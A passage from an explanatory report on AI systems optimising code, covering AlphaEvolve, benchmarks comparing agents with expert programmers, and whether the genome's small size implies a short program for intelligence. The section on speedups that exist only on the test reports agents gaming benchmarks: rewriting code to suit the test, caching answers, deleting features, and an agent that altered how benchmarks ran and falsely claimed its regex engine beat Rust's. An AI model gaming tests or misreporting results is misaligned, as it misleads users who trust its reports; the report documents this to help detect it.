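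| Attention, a central calculation in language models | Kernel 32% faster in one configuration | Tests on random inputs, then a check by human experts |
| An arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips | Removed unnecessary bits | Verification by the chip's designers |

The scheduling result is a short formula. A data centre wastes capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has idle processors, or the reverse. For each suitable machine, the program calculates *c*, the share of the free processor capacity that a job would take, and *m*, the share of the free memory. It then sends the job to the machine with the highest score:

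score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free, *m* is only 0.1 and the score is −5.8. So the job goes to the first machine and uses its cores and memory evenly, leaving the second machine's cores free for jobs that need more memory. The team found the formula with a simulator and tested it on recent data the search hadn't seen. After Google adopted it, measurements in the data centres agreed with the simulator.

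The kernel result is more relevant to AI progress. Like Schardl's program, the kernel works in blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Engineers had written rules for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve wrote better ones in days, which would have taken engineers months. Half of the matrix shapes were used for the search and the other half for testing. The kernel became 23 per cent faster but the training run only 1 per cent shorter, which suggests that this kernel accounted for about a twentieth of training time. The faster kernel reduced running cost but did not improve AI software efficiency.

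### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a small new algorithm that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices using 48 multiplications. The obvious method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4-by-4 matrix as a 2-by-2 matrix of blocks and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

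AlphaEvolve found that algorithm by improving a program that searches for such algorithms. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard numerical search program, which it improved through 15 rounds of edits. The evaluator scored each version by the fewest multiplications it achieved, and rounded the numbers in the answer so that the method would be exact. The improved search programs beat the best known count for 14 of the matrix sizes tested. For multiplying two 3-by-3 matrices, they only matched the record of 23, which dates from 1976.

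The saving from 49 multiplications to 48 grows when a program applies the method to blocks within blocks. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of the previous section, which allow six levels of blocks, it would come to about 12 per cent fewer multiplications. This count leaves out additions and the time spent moving data, so it isn't a measured speedup. The 48 multiplications also use complex numbers, which have two parts, and each multiplication takes at least three ordinary ones. A single use of this algorithm would therefore save nothing on the ordinary numbers in a neural network.

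Some methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they don't work on blocks within blocks, so Novikov and colleagues don't count them as earlier solutions to the same problem.

### The successors

Other groups soon built open versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. With the same settings and computing budget, it also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is weaker because it uses published scores without giving both systems the same budget. Still, the open systems seem to have caught up on a good part of the public problems. Outsiders can't repeat the data-centre and Gemini results, which depend on Google's machines and workloads.

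Another approach is to divide the work between several agents. In *STARK* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta used one agent to plan a change to a kernel, another to write it and a third to repair code that failed. The system keeps every attempt in a tree, so it can return to an older version when changes to the latest one stop helping. Some of its kernels ran up to 16 times faster than those of simpler AI agents, but this doesn't show how such systems compare with expert programmers. Dong and colleagues found it very hard even to beat the code they started with. The models often proposed a suitable change, such as splitting the computation into blocks, but failed to write valid code for it.

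### Where the loop breaks down

All of these systems depend on their tests, and a faster program may pass them and still be wrong. Suppose a new version gives a wrong answer on one input in a million. A thousand random tests would miss the error 99.9 per cent of the time. A search also tries far more versions than a person would, so it has more chances to find a wrong one that passes.

STOKE failed in a related way on a routine that rounds a number up to the next power of two. In binary, the right answer always contains a single 1, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit on each test. That program gets a nearly perfect score even though it does none of the work needed to compute the answer. STOKE couldn't find a correct program from scratch for this routine or for two others with the same problem.

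A theorem prover solves this for short pieces of code without loops. For larger programs, the AlphaEvolve team often avoided the problem by letting the search change only choices that couldn't affect the answer, such as block sizes. This is safe, but it rules out replacing the algorithm. For attention, where AlphaEvolve could change the code itself, people had to confirm that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

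Speed is easier to measure, but a measurement applies only to the machine and inputs in the test. Google's scheduling formula suits the mix of jobs in Google's data centres and might do badly elsewhere. The 32 per cent speed gain in attention was for one configuration of one model. Testing on unseen data, as the team did for scheduling and kernels, shows that a gain extends beyond the examples used in the search, but not that it will hold on a new chip.

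Writing a good evaluator can take a lot of expert time. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells users to start with working code and specify how to score it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering unstated constraints and the scoring that would lead to valid solutions. Luu's estimate that optimisation has become a thousand times cheaper may therefore hold mainly where a good test already exists.

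Some goals have no automatic score. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to judge whether code is simple, but that judgment is subjective, and the search may exploit the model's quirks. Novikov and colleagues consider the need for an automatic evaluator to be their system's main limitation, and they exclude work that requires experiments by hand.

AI research has many goals that a computer could score, but only with a lot of computation. To learn whether a new training method improves a large model, a team would have to train the model with it. The training run in the first section used 10,000 chips for 29 days. That is about 7 million chip-hours, or some 70,000 times what AlphaEvolve can use on a candidate. A search for better training methods would have to use much smaller models, and an improvement that works on a small model may disappear on a large one.

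## How AI agents compare with expert programmers at making code faster

Coding agents have made some expertly written programs more than a hundred times faster, but in other tests they have failed to match improvements that developers had already made to their own projects. Some researchers have agents work on software that experts have already tuned, and some give agents and people the same problem and the same number of hours. Others test whether an agent can match a speedup that a developer made to a real project.

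### Beating the developers' own software

The strongest results come from a University of Ljubljana study, *Is Manual Software Optimization a Thing of the Past?* (Poličar, Špendl and Hočevar, 2026). The researchers gave three scientific computing problems to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. They decided what each program had to do, what counted as a correct answer and how the agent should check its work. The agent then worked alone, in some cases for several hours. The experts who later reviewed its code included the original developers of openTSNE and Orca, two of the programs it had tried to beat.

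openTSNE turns data with many measurements per item into a map on which similar items lie close together. The agent worked on its main phase overnight. After each change it ran the project's 174 tests, and it kept only changes that made the program faster. It tried about 60 ideas and kept 34, including a better memory layout, more parallel work and a simplified formula. With 500,000 items, the main phase ran 4.4 to 7.7 times faster, depending on the method and the number of processor threads. That phase takes 80 to 90 per cent of the total running time, so the whole program would be roughly 2.6 to 4.6 times faster. These are all constant-factor gains, in a program that its developers already considered highly optimised.

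The next problem was to score how active different groups of genes are in a sample. For 2,000 groups and 1,000 samples, the fastest existing program took 5 minutes and the agent's took 2.2 seconds, a 136-fold speedup. People had already found a formula that needs only the genes in a group instead of every gene in the sample, but the existing package that used it was coded too inefficiently to benefit from it. The agent made the formula fast by rewriting the calculation as a matrix multiplication that skips the zeros.

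The agent found a new algorithm for counting graphlets, which are small patterns of connected points in a network, such as triangles. Researchers count how often each point occupies each position in these patterns. Orca, a widely used program for this that Hočevar co-wrote in 2014, took 35 minutes on a network of about 22,000 human proteins with 340,000 links. The agent's program took 13 seconds, which is about 160 times faster. Checking every pattern one by one would have taken an estimated three and a half days. In tests on random networks, doubling the number of links multiplied the running time by roughly 16 for the one-by-one method, 8 for Orca and 4 for the new algorithm, so the agent's lead over Orca grows as networks get denser.

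Graphlet counting supports the argument's first premise much better than matrix multiplication does, because nobody seems to have had a graphlet counter nearly this fast. Still, Poličar and colleagues chose the problems and report only three, so we can't infer from the study how often an agent would do this well. The study also had no human competitor, and a specialist who set out to beat Orca in 2026 might have succeeded too.

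### Racing people against the clock

A more direct comparison comes from a hiring test that Anthropic's own models repeatedly made ineffective. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the test, which Anthropic uses to find engineers who can make AI code run faster. Applicants, who may use AI tools, get a slow program for a simulated AI chip and try to make it finish in as few clock cycles as possible. More than 1,000 people have completed the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at the company.

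Applicants originally had four hours. Claude Opus 4, which Hume tried around May 2025, beat almost all of them within that limit. Hume then made the problem harder and cut the time to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any applicant had reached in two hours, and that applicant had relied heavily on Claude 4. The starting count in the table comes from documentation on Mintlify, and the other figures are Hume's.

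| Who | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code, two-hour version | – | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Best applicant, with help from Claude 4 | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with extra computing | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extra computing | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with extra computing | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
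| Claude Opus 4.5, with an improved set-up | Many hours | 1,363 |
| Best person | No limit | Substantially fewer than 1,363 |

Anthropic hasn't published the best person's exact cycle count. Extra time helped Opus 4.5 less than it helped people. When the model had 11.5 hours instead of 2 in the same set-up, its code took only 6 per cent fewer cycles. In one session it stopped early because it had concluded, as most applicants do, that the chip's memory speed ruled out further progress. After Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it thought for a while and found the trick.

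These figures stop at Opus 4.5. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so the human lead may already have gone.

Hume's attempts to replace the test give some idea of what the model was good at. One candidate was to rearrange data in a chip's memory, a problem based on one of the trickier jobs Hume had done at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 solved it when it had longer to think. Engineers have struggled with that kind of problem on many machines, and Hume suspects the model had learned from their work. Hume then wrote puzzles for an imaginary machine with a tiny and very odd set of instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first one Hume tried, and people did better than it on the rest.

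Anthropic also measures how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 its models made the program about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 about 52 times faster. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, so the newer model is well ahead of a person with one working day. We can't tell how it would compare with a person who had a month, who would presumably get past a 4-fold gain. A 52-fold gain would not carry over to training a large model, because specialists have already tuned most of that code.

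### Repeating what developers did

Agents look much weaker when they have to match improvements that developers made to real projects. For *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of 10 codebases for changes that had made the software faster, and turned them into 102 tasks. In each task, the agent gets the code from before the change and a script to speed up. The agent passes if it achieves at least 95 per cent of the developer's speedup, according to the guide *GSO* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

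Under this strict rule, an agent that makes the script 9 times faster fails if the developer made it 10 times faster. An agent that makes it 100 times faster gets no more credit than one that barely passes, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that agents were better than the developers.

When the GSO benchmark came out, the best model passed fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, according to the project's website. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25 per cent, according to a winter update from GSO (2025). By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had passed 44 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 had passed 40 per cent, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*.

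SWE-fficiency, a benchmark with 498 code-optimization tasks, gives partial credit by scoring an agent's speedup as a share of the expert's. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 results in which agents scored under 0.23. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page, last updated in June 2026, lists a score of 0.348 for the model MiniMax M3. That score comes from the model's developer, and the page lists no verified results, so it's weak evidence of progress.

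Epoch AI describes AlgoTune as a set of 154 tasks, such as compressing files and encrypting data, in which an agent's program has to beat a reference version built from popular libraries such as SciPy. The score is the harmonic mean of the speedups, so a few very large ones barely affect it. An agent that made one program 100 times faster and left another unchanged would score 1.98. Poličar and colleagues note that in the first results, from 2025, the models got only small speedups over mature libraries and didn't find better algorithms.

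GSO and SWE-fficiency are somewhat unfair to agents as a comparison with people. Every task comes from code in which a developer found a worthwhile speedup, so the benchmarks leave out code where developers looked and found nothing. Human experts would probably do badly on a benchmark built from agents' successes, such as the graphlet counter. However, agents do have the advantage of working on code that is already known to be improvable.

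### Whole applications

The newest models have also faced a harder kind of test, in which nobody points them to a slow function. For *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 32 scientific programs from supercomputing competitions and gave agents eight hours on each. The agents could change almost anything, including the algorithms, compiler settings and libraries, as long as the program still produced the required results. The researchers then timed the finished programs on inputs the agents hadn't seen.

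Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, with an average speedup of 3.8 times. Its versions of all 32 programs were correct and at least 1.25 times faster, and 23 were at least twice as fast. GPT-6 Astra at least doubled the speed of 17 programs, and its average speedup was 2.4 times. These speedups are relative to the programs the agents started with, so we can't tell from them whether a specialist would have done better.

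Whole applications are difficult partly because changes interact. Liu and colleagues took one agent's version of GROMACS, a program for simulating molecules, and altered only the settings for building and running it. Its speed varied from 0.29 to 2.12 times that of the original. In a different program, one code change gained 1 per cent by itself but 540 per cent once another change was in place. An agent that tries ideas one at a time and keeps only those that help immediately could easily discard such a change.

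### Speedups that exist only on the test

An agent can also get a good score without making a program faster in normal use. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 12 deliberately slow programs. Each agent combined a language model with software that lets it edit and run code. A few of the speedups in the first round were far larger than any that passed later checks. The researchers found in the logs that one agent had worked out how the test used the program and rewritten the code to suit the test. On an equation solver, agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 independently found the same shortcut for producing the answers.

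Cui and colleagues threw out such results and reran the affected tasks under stricter rules. The valid speedups averaged 3 to 10 times, depending on the agent. They admit that valid and false speedups are hard to separate, because a company that always runs the same job may want code that suits only that job. The same code gives a false speedup when the user needs the program for other work too.

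The GSO team had the same problem. According to their post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, models stored answers for repeated calls and deleted features to save time. Most of these tricks failed the 95 per cent rule, but between 1 and 5 per cent of attempts still involved one. The GSO leaderboard now also shows scores with the detected tricks removed.

One of Luu's experiments with cheap optimisation, described in *The benchmarkpocalypse*, went wrong. He wanted a regular-expression engine, the part of a search tool that finds text fitting a pattern, such as any date or any email address. He left GPT-5.6 Sol running in a loop for a month to build one, with almost no supervision. It could measure its progress on rebar, a large public set of speed tests, but he told it not to tailor the engine to them. By the end, the new engine was supposedly 1.4 times faster on rebar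 than the engine in Rust's standard regex package, which Luu considers the fastest general-purpose engine.

Luu then tried the engine on speed tests from the search tool ripgrep that he had kept hidden from the agent. The engine was about 10 times slower than Rust's, and some searches took so long that he gave up waiting. After he told the agent that he was also judging it on hidden tests, the agent reduced the gap to 2.4 times, or about 4 times on the tests he thought mattered.

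The claim about rebar was also false. The agent had changed how the tests ran, and when Luu ran them properly, the agent's engine was 1.5 times slower than Rust's. After a few more hours of work, the agent again claimed that its engine was faster than Rust's. Luu looked for about a minute and found that, for one pattern, the engine reported the number of matches without reading the text.

He had left out strict safeguards to see what would happen, and he warns that other numbers in his quickly written post may be wrong. A program 1.5 times slower than the best engine is still impressive when it took him only a few minutes of typing. But he found the problems only because he looked for them, and someone who trusted the agent's report would have believed they had the fastest engine in the world.

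Better tests can stop much of this. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), the judging program generates new inputs from secret seeds for each timing and shows the agent only the speedup. It flagged only 54 of 10,633 submissions as suspicious. On that benchmark, models that anyone can download beat automatic tools for spreading work over many processors by up to 5 times.

### Changes sent to open-source projects

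Agents also propose changes to public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, where each project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance changes by agents with 1,130 by people. The agents used much the same techniques as the people, but maintainers merged only 54 per cent of the agents' changes, compared with 73 per cent of the human ones. Agents also backed up their claims with benchmarks less often (46 per cent against 57 per cent), though this difference had disappeared by June 2026.

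A lower merge rate may have little to do with the quality of the code. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 performance fixes by agents and found that acceptance depended mainly on the project's history with agents. The merge rate rose from about a third to 70 per cent as an agent built up a record in a project. Maintainers gave no reason for 61 per cent of rejections.

They also reran some of the fixes, which is much better evidence. Of 23 rejected fixes that came with a measured speedup, only 6 achieved it. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the gain, 3 gave a smaller one, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that nobody had tested. The samples are small, and for the rejected fixes the researchers mostly had to use test workloads built by agents. They didn't rerun a matching set of human fixes,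 so we don't know whether people do better. In the larger comparison by Peng and colleagues, about half of the changes that came with supporting evidence gave no performance figure, for both agents and people.

Maintainers don't always check agents' claims about speed. An agent called Devin submitted a fix to the scheduling software Cal.com and reported that it cut a slow calculation from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the fix 1.1 hours later, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

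### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because some studies tested newer models. The best score on GSO rose from under 5 per cent to 44 per cent in little more than a year. The fixes that Qi and colleagues studied date from November 2025 or earlier, so they came from much weaker models than the one in the Ljubljana study. But the age of the models can't explain all of it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both date from mid-2026, yet one spent a month on an engine that lost to Rust's, while the other took several hours to beat Orca by a factor of 160.

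A more likely explanation for those two results is that graphlet counting has a much clearer goal. A count is either right or wrong, and the agent could check its answers by comparing them with Orca's or by counting the patterns one by one. A better counting algorithm is also likely to be faster on most networks. A regular-expression engine has to handle short and long texts and simple and complicated patterns, and code that speeds up one kind of search may slow down another. The agent was told not to tailor the engine to the tests, but it wasn't told which other searches mattered. When Luu later had an agent tune the same engine to his own past searches, the engine slightly outperformed the standard ripgrep on searches that hadn't been used for the tuning.

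Rust's engine may also have been harder to beat than Orca. Its developers can use rebar to compare it with rival engines and see where it is slow, so they have probably already made the obvious improvements.

Agents also tend to stop too early. In a small experiment on two programs, Cui and colleagues had each agent write notes on what it had tried, then started a new session from those notes and the improved code. The new session made the program faster in all eight trials, by between 2 per cent and about two and a half times. A benchmark that allows only one session can therefore understate what a model can do. The result of a single run can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 made one text-processing program 23 times faster in one agent framework, but only 4 per cent faster in another.

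### Superhuman against whom

The graphlet counter is superhuman in the sense that it's far faster than anything people had written for the job. The gene-scoring program also easily beat the best software available, and the new version of openTSNE beat a program that specialists had tuned by hand. In each case, though, the agent's program was compared with a finished one by people who weren't competing and had worked on it for as long as they thought worthwhile.

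The people who took the hiring test were trying to win. Opus 4.5 beat every applicant when it had two hours and extra computing power, but it lost to the best person working without a time limit. In mid-2026, agents still failed more than half of the tasks on GSO, so they weren't yet reliably as good as the developers who wrote the original improvements.

Much of the agents' advantage seems to come from the number of ideas they can try. Luu reports that Jamie Brandon, an engineer to whom Anthropic offered a performance job, attempted the company's test and then had Claude continue from where he had stopped. Claude got a much better result. Brandon had already thought of many of its changes but hadn't got round to them, and he would never have tried others without weeks to spend on the problem. An agent's single attempt can be worse than an expert's. Another programmer told Luu that a model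 took about 20 rounds to produce vector code as good as he wanted. The second premise requires a programmer of superhuman skill, but a tireless programmer of ordinary skill could produce many of these results, though the graphlet algorithm is harder to explain that way.

At Anthropic, performance engineers still have plenty to do. Hume says their work is now mostly difficult debugging, designing systems, finding ways to verify that they are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Hume wanted to test applicants on these skills instead, but couldn't find a way to score them objectively in a short test.

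## What the small size of the genome shows about the size of an intelligent program

Almost all the gains described so far reduced the computing resources needed to run programs, but the argument's third premise is about code size. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and a brain grows from it, so a program for intelligence may not need to be long either. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known defender of this reasoning. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called its starting point "utterly false", and most of the objections came up in their dispute.

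### How much the genome can hold

DNA is a chain of small chemical units, each of one of four kinds: A, T, C or G. In a cell, each unit sits opposite a partner that it determines completely, so biologists count the units in pairs. It takes 2 bits to choose one of four possibilities, and the genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Almost every cell holds two copies, one from each parent, for a total of 1.55 gigabytes. Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?* adds up the chromosomes and gets slightly less, 1.51 gigabytes for a woman and 1.49 for a man, because the 3.1 billion figure includes both an X and a Y chromosome. The two copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

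Much of this DNA may do nothing. Biologists disagree about how much, largely because they mean different things by "functional". The ENCODE project, which mapped biochemical activity in the genome, counted any stretch with certain kinds of activity and classed 80 per cent of the genome as functional. Other researchers count only DNA in which mutations tend to be harmful, so that natural selection removes them. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) reports that such studies give 3 to 15 per cent.

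| Estimate | Functional share | Size of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| ENCODE | 80% | 620 MB |
| Comparisons between species, highest | 15% | 116 MB |
| Rands and colleagues | 8.2% | 64 MB |
| Comparisons between species, lowest | 3% | 23 MB |

*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) compared pairs of mammals to find stretches that had gained or lost less DNA than chance would produce. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead used differences among living people, and estimated that mutations are harmful in about 7 to 9 per cent of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins. The two methods give similar answers, which is reassuring.

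*The extent of functionality in the human genome* defends ENCODE, arguing that the low estimates rest on the questionable assumption that transposable elements (stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in the genome) are mostly useless. But inactive transposable elements make up between half and two-thirds of the human genome, which is hard to reconcile with a functional share of 80 per cent. The lungfish also has 60 times as much DNA as a person, though nobody thinks it needs 60 times as many instructions.

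The second definition is better for estimating the size of a program, because if almost any change to a stretch of DNA is harmless, the exact sequence can't be storing much that the body depends on. If a tenth of the genome is functional, that part holds about 78 megabytes, or 155 counting both copies. The dispute isn't very important here, though, since even by ENCODE's figure the genome is smaller than many computer games.

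Kurzweil's estimate for the brain is lower still. In the press report that Myers quotes, Kurzweil starts with 800 million bytes for the whole genome, compresses them to 50 million and assigns half of that to the brain. Those 25 million bytes come to about a million lines of code. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he puts the useful information in the entire genome at 23 million bytes.

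Kurzweil's compression step is doubtful. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes him as reducing the genome from 800 million bytes to 50 million by lossless compression, which shortens a file without discarding anything. He relies on the genome's many repeated sequences, but the best methods Dynomight knows of save only about 25 per cent on a single copy, which would leave some 580 megabytes. The 50 million figure is easier to defend as an estimate of the functional part of the genome, since it is about 6.5 per cent of the total. Kurzweil then assigns half of those bytes to the brain, which looks like a guess.

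Dynomight proposes a different measure, the shortest DNA that would still grow into a person with the same appearance and abilities. This would leave out useless DNA and encode the rest more compactly. Nobody knows how much shorter it would be, but Dynomight guesses 75 to 98 per cent, which leaves 30 to 375 megabytes from both copies of the genome. (The article prints 60 to 750 megabytes because it counts the two bits per unit twice.)

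### Too small to list the wiring

The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) connections between them. Suppose the genome contained a list of these connections. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so the list would need

10<sup>14</sup> × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits ≈ 450 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times what one copy of the genome can hold, and the list doesn't include how strong each connection is. Kurzweil estimates the ratio at a million.

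Unlike the human genome, the genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* could contain a complete wiring diagram. The worm has only 302 neurons, and a table showing which of them connect to which would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*).

The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. A rule can be as simple as "connect every neuron to its four nearest neighbours", which describes a grid of any size in a single line. Other rules use molecules on the surface of cells, so that a growing nerve fibre connects only to cells that carry the right ones. A genome can also describe one small circuit and have the body repeat it. Kurzweil's example is the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in skills such as catching a ball, where a module of four types of neuron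 recurs about ten billion times.

Rules like these can produce a lot of detail, but they can't produce particular useful detail unless something specifies it. Suppose a program generates a random landscape from a starting number, and a player wants one arrangement of hills that takes 100 bits to describe. The player would have to try about 2<sup>100</sup> starting numbers, or roughly 10<sup>30</sup>, to find it. The program generates the landscape, but the 100 bits come from the choice of number. Similarly, an animal that saves energy when it is starving needs a link between particular groups of brain cells. Nothing in chemistry favours that link over thousands of useless ones, so the genome has to specify it, and the genome has room for only a limited number of such arrangements.

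Chance supplies much of the rest of the brain's detail, such as the exact branching of each neuron. Only learning adds large amounts of useful detail that the genome doesn't specify, because that detail comes from the world. For example, a child learning a language picks up thousands of words that aren't in the genome.

### Why genomes stay short

Copying errors limit how long a genome can be. Suppose people pass on a message by copying it out, with a chance *m* of an error in each character. A message of *L* characters comes through without an error with probability (1 − *m*)<sup>*L*</sup>. If each message is copied *T* times, the average number of perfect copies is *T*(1 − *m*)<sup>*L*</sup>. The message survives only if this is at least 1:

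*T*(1 − *m*)<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ 1, so *L* ≤ ln *T* / −ln(1 − *m*)

| Copies of each message | Chance of error per character | Longest message that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 229 characters |
| 100 | 1% | 458 characters |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,301 characters |

If a 280-character message is copied ten times with a 1 per cent chance of error per character, an average of only 0.6 copies are perfect, so the original soon disappears. Making 100 copies instead would only double the length of message that can be preserved, whereas cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent would multiply it by ten.

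The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit for genomes in 1971. It was a puzzle for theories about the origin of life, because early molecules must have copied themselves badly. According to *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, even an optimistic error rate of 1 per cent limits a genome to about 100 units. A genome of that length can describe only a fragment of a protein.

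The formula can't be applied directly to people, because human DNA is never copied perfectly. It picks up about 1.2 errors per 100 million base pairs in each generation, so a child has about 77 new mutations across both copies of the genome. Most are harmless. If a tenth of the genome is functional and 40 per cent of the mutations there do damage, a child has about three new harmful ones. Only about one child in twenty would have none, so by the simple rule each adult would need some twenty children. The biologist Dan Graur used similar reasoning to argue that very little of the genome can be functional. With the mutation rates that Galeota-Sprung and colleagues use, his limit is about 2 per cent.

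Galeota-Sprung and colleagues reject this because Graur compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations, and no such person will ever exist. Selection acts on differences between people who all carry many harmful mutations. Parents also shuffle their DNA, so in Dynomight's example, a couple with ten harmful mutations each may have one child with 13 and another with 7. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues therefore compare the average person with the fittest person likely to exist in a population of a billion. If a tenth of the genome is functional, that person needs to be at most 1.9 times as fit as the average, whereas Graur's ideal person would have to be 24 times as fit. They conclude that harmful mutations probably don't set a tight limit on the functional share.

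Evolution could raise any such limit by copying DNA more accurately, but improvements become harder to select for as errors become rarer. Suppose mutations ruin 10 per cent of an animal's offspring. Cutting that to 1 per cent saves 9 offspring in every hundred, and cutting it again to 0.1 per cent saves fewer than one. In a small population, luck has more influence than such a small advantage, so accuracy stops improving. Biologists call this limit the drift barrier. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?* describes a broad pattern that fits the theory, with mutation rates hundreds of times higher in vertebrates than in single-celled organisms with huge populations. But it is unclear whether the theory explains differences among mammals. A related theory predicts that species with small populations should accumulate more DNA, because selection is too weak to remove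 the excess. *Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes* found no solid evidence for that.

Selection also adds information slowly. In the 1960s, the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that our ancestors' genomes had gained about 0.2 bits a year since the Cambrian period, when most of the main animal groups appeared. Over 500 million years, that is only 12.5 megabytes. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022), Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved a general limit on how fast selection can add information, which depends on the population's size and how much fitness varies within it. They think the human genome probably contains far less than the 6 billion bits it has room for.

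Genomes are short mainly because evolution can't build or maintain long ones. Programmers don't have this problem, since a computer can copy a file of any length without errors. The genome is evidence that at least one short program for growing a brain exists, but not that the easiest intelligent program for people to write would be short.

### Compressing a trained network

Shuvaev and colleagues in Anthony Zador's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory tested whether a small set of wiring rules can give a network a useful skill before it has learned anything. Zador calls the gap in size between the genome and the brain's wiring the "genomic bottleneck".

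They used a large artificial neural network to represent the brain and a small one to represent the genome. The large network does a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and each of its neurons has a label made of 0s and 1s. The small network takes the labels of any two neurons and calculates how strong the connection between them should be, so it can generate the whole large network one connection at a time.

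The training goes in rounds:

1. The researchers give the large network random connections and train it briefly on the task.
2. They train the small network to predict the strengths of those connections from the labels.
3. They throw away the large network's connections and replace them with the small network's predictions.
4. They train the large network again from there, and repeat.

The small network can't store every connection, so over many rounds the large network's wiring becomes both useful and easy to describe. The test is how well the large network does the task immediately after step 3, with no further training.

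| Task | Compression | Score with no further training | Score of the fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of thing | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on either task. When the researchers shuffled the connections generated for the digit task, the score fell to that level, so the arrangement of the connections mattered. In the video game BeamRider, the network played almost as well from the start as a fully trained one, even after about 3,500-fold compression.

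The compressed rules sometimes worked for new tasks. The researchers took rules learned from photographs and tested them on pictures of house numbers. The generated network learned these as fast as one that had inherited every connection directly, although it inherited 92 times fewer numbers. When the researchers passed on only the network's first layer, which detects simple visual features, the generated version reached 50 per cent in 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 for the direct copy. But rules learned from handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that the digits were too easy to require general knowledge about images.

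The experiment supports the idea that a short description can contain an innate skill, but its compression factors are between about 5 and 4,000, and a human genome would need about 600,000. Larger networks might allow more compression, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. The tasks are also narrow, and the researchers didn't try to compress a general ability to learn new subjects.

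Step 2 also differs from evolution, because the researchers adjust the "genome" to match what the large network has learned, as if parents could write their lessons into their children's DNA. They accept that this is biologically unrealistic and used it because it is much faster than trial and error. So the result shows that compact wiring rules exist for these tasks, but not that blind search would find them in a reasonable time.

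### From a genome to an AI program

Kurzweil drew a modest conclusion, in answer to people who thought that a system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) quotes him as saying that the genome was never his method for working out how the brain functions. He wanted to study the brain itself for that. He and Myers agree that nobody can work out how the brain functions by reading DNA.

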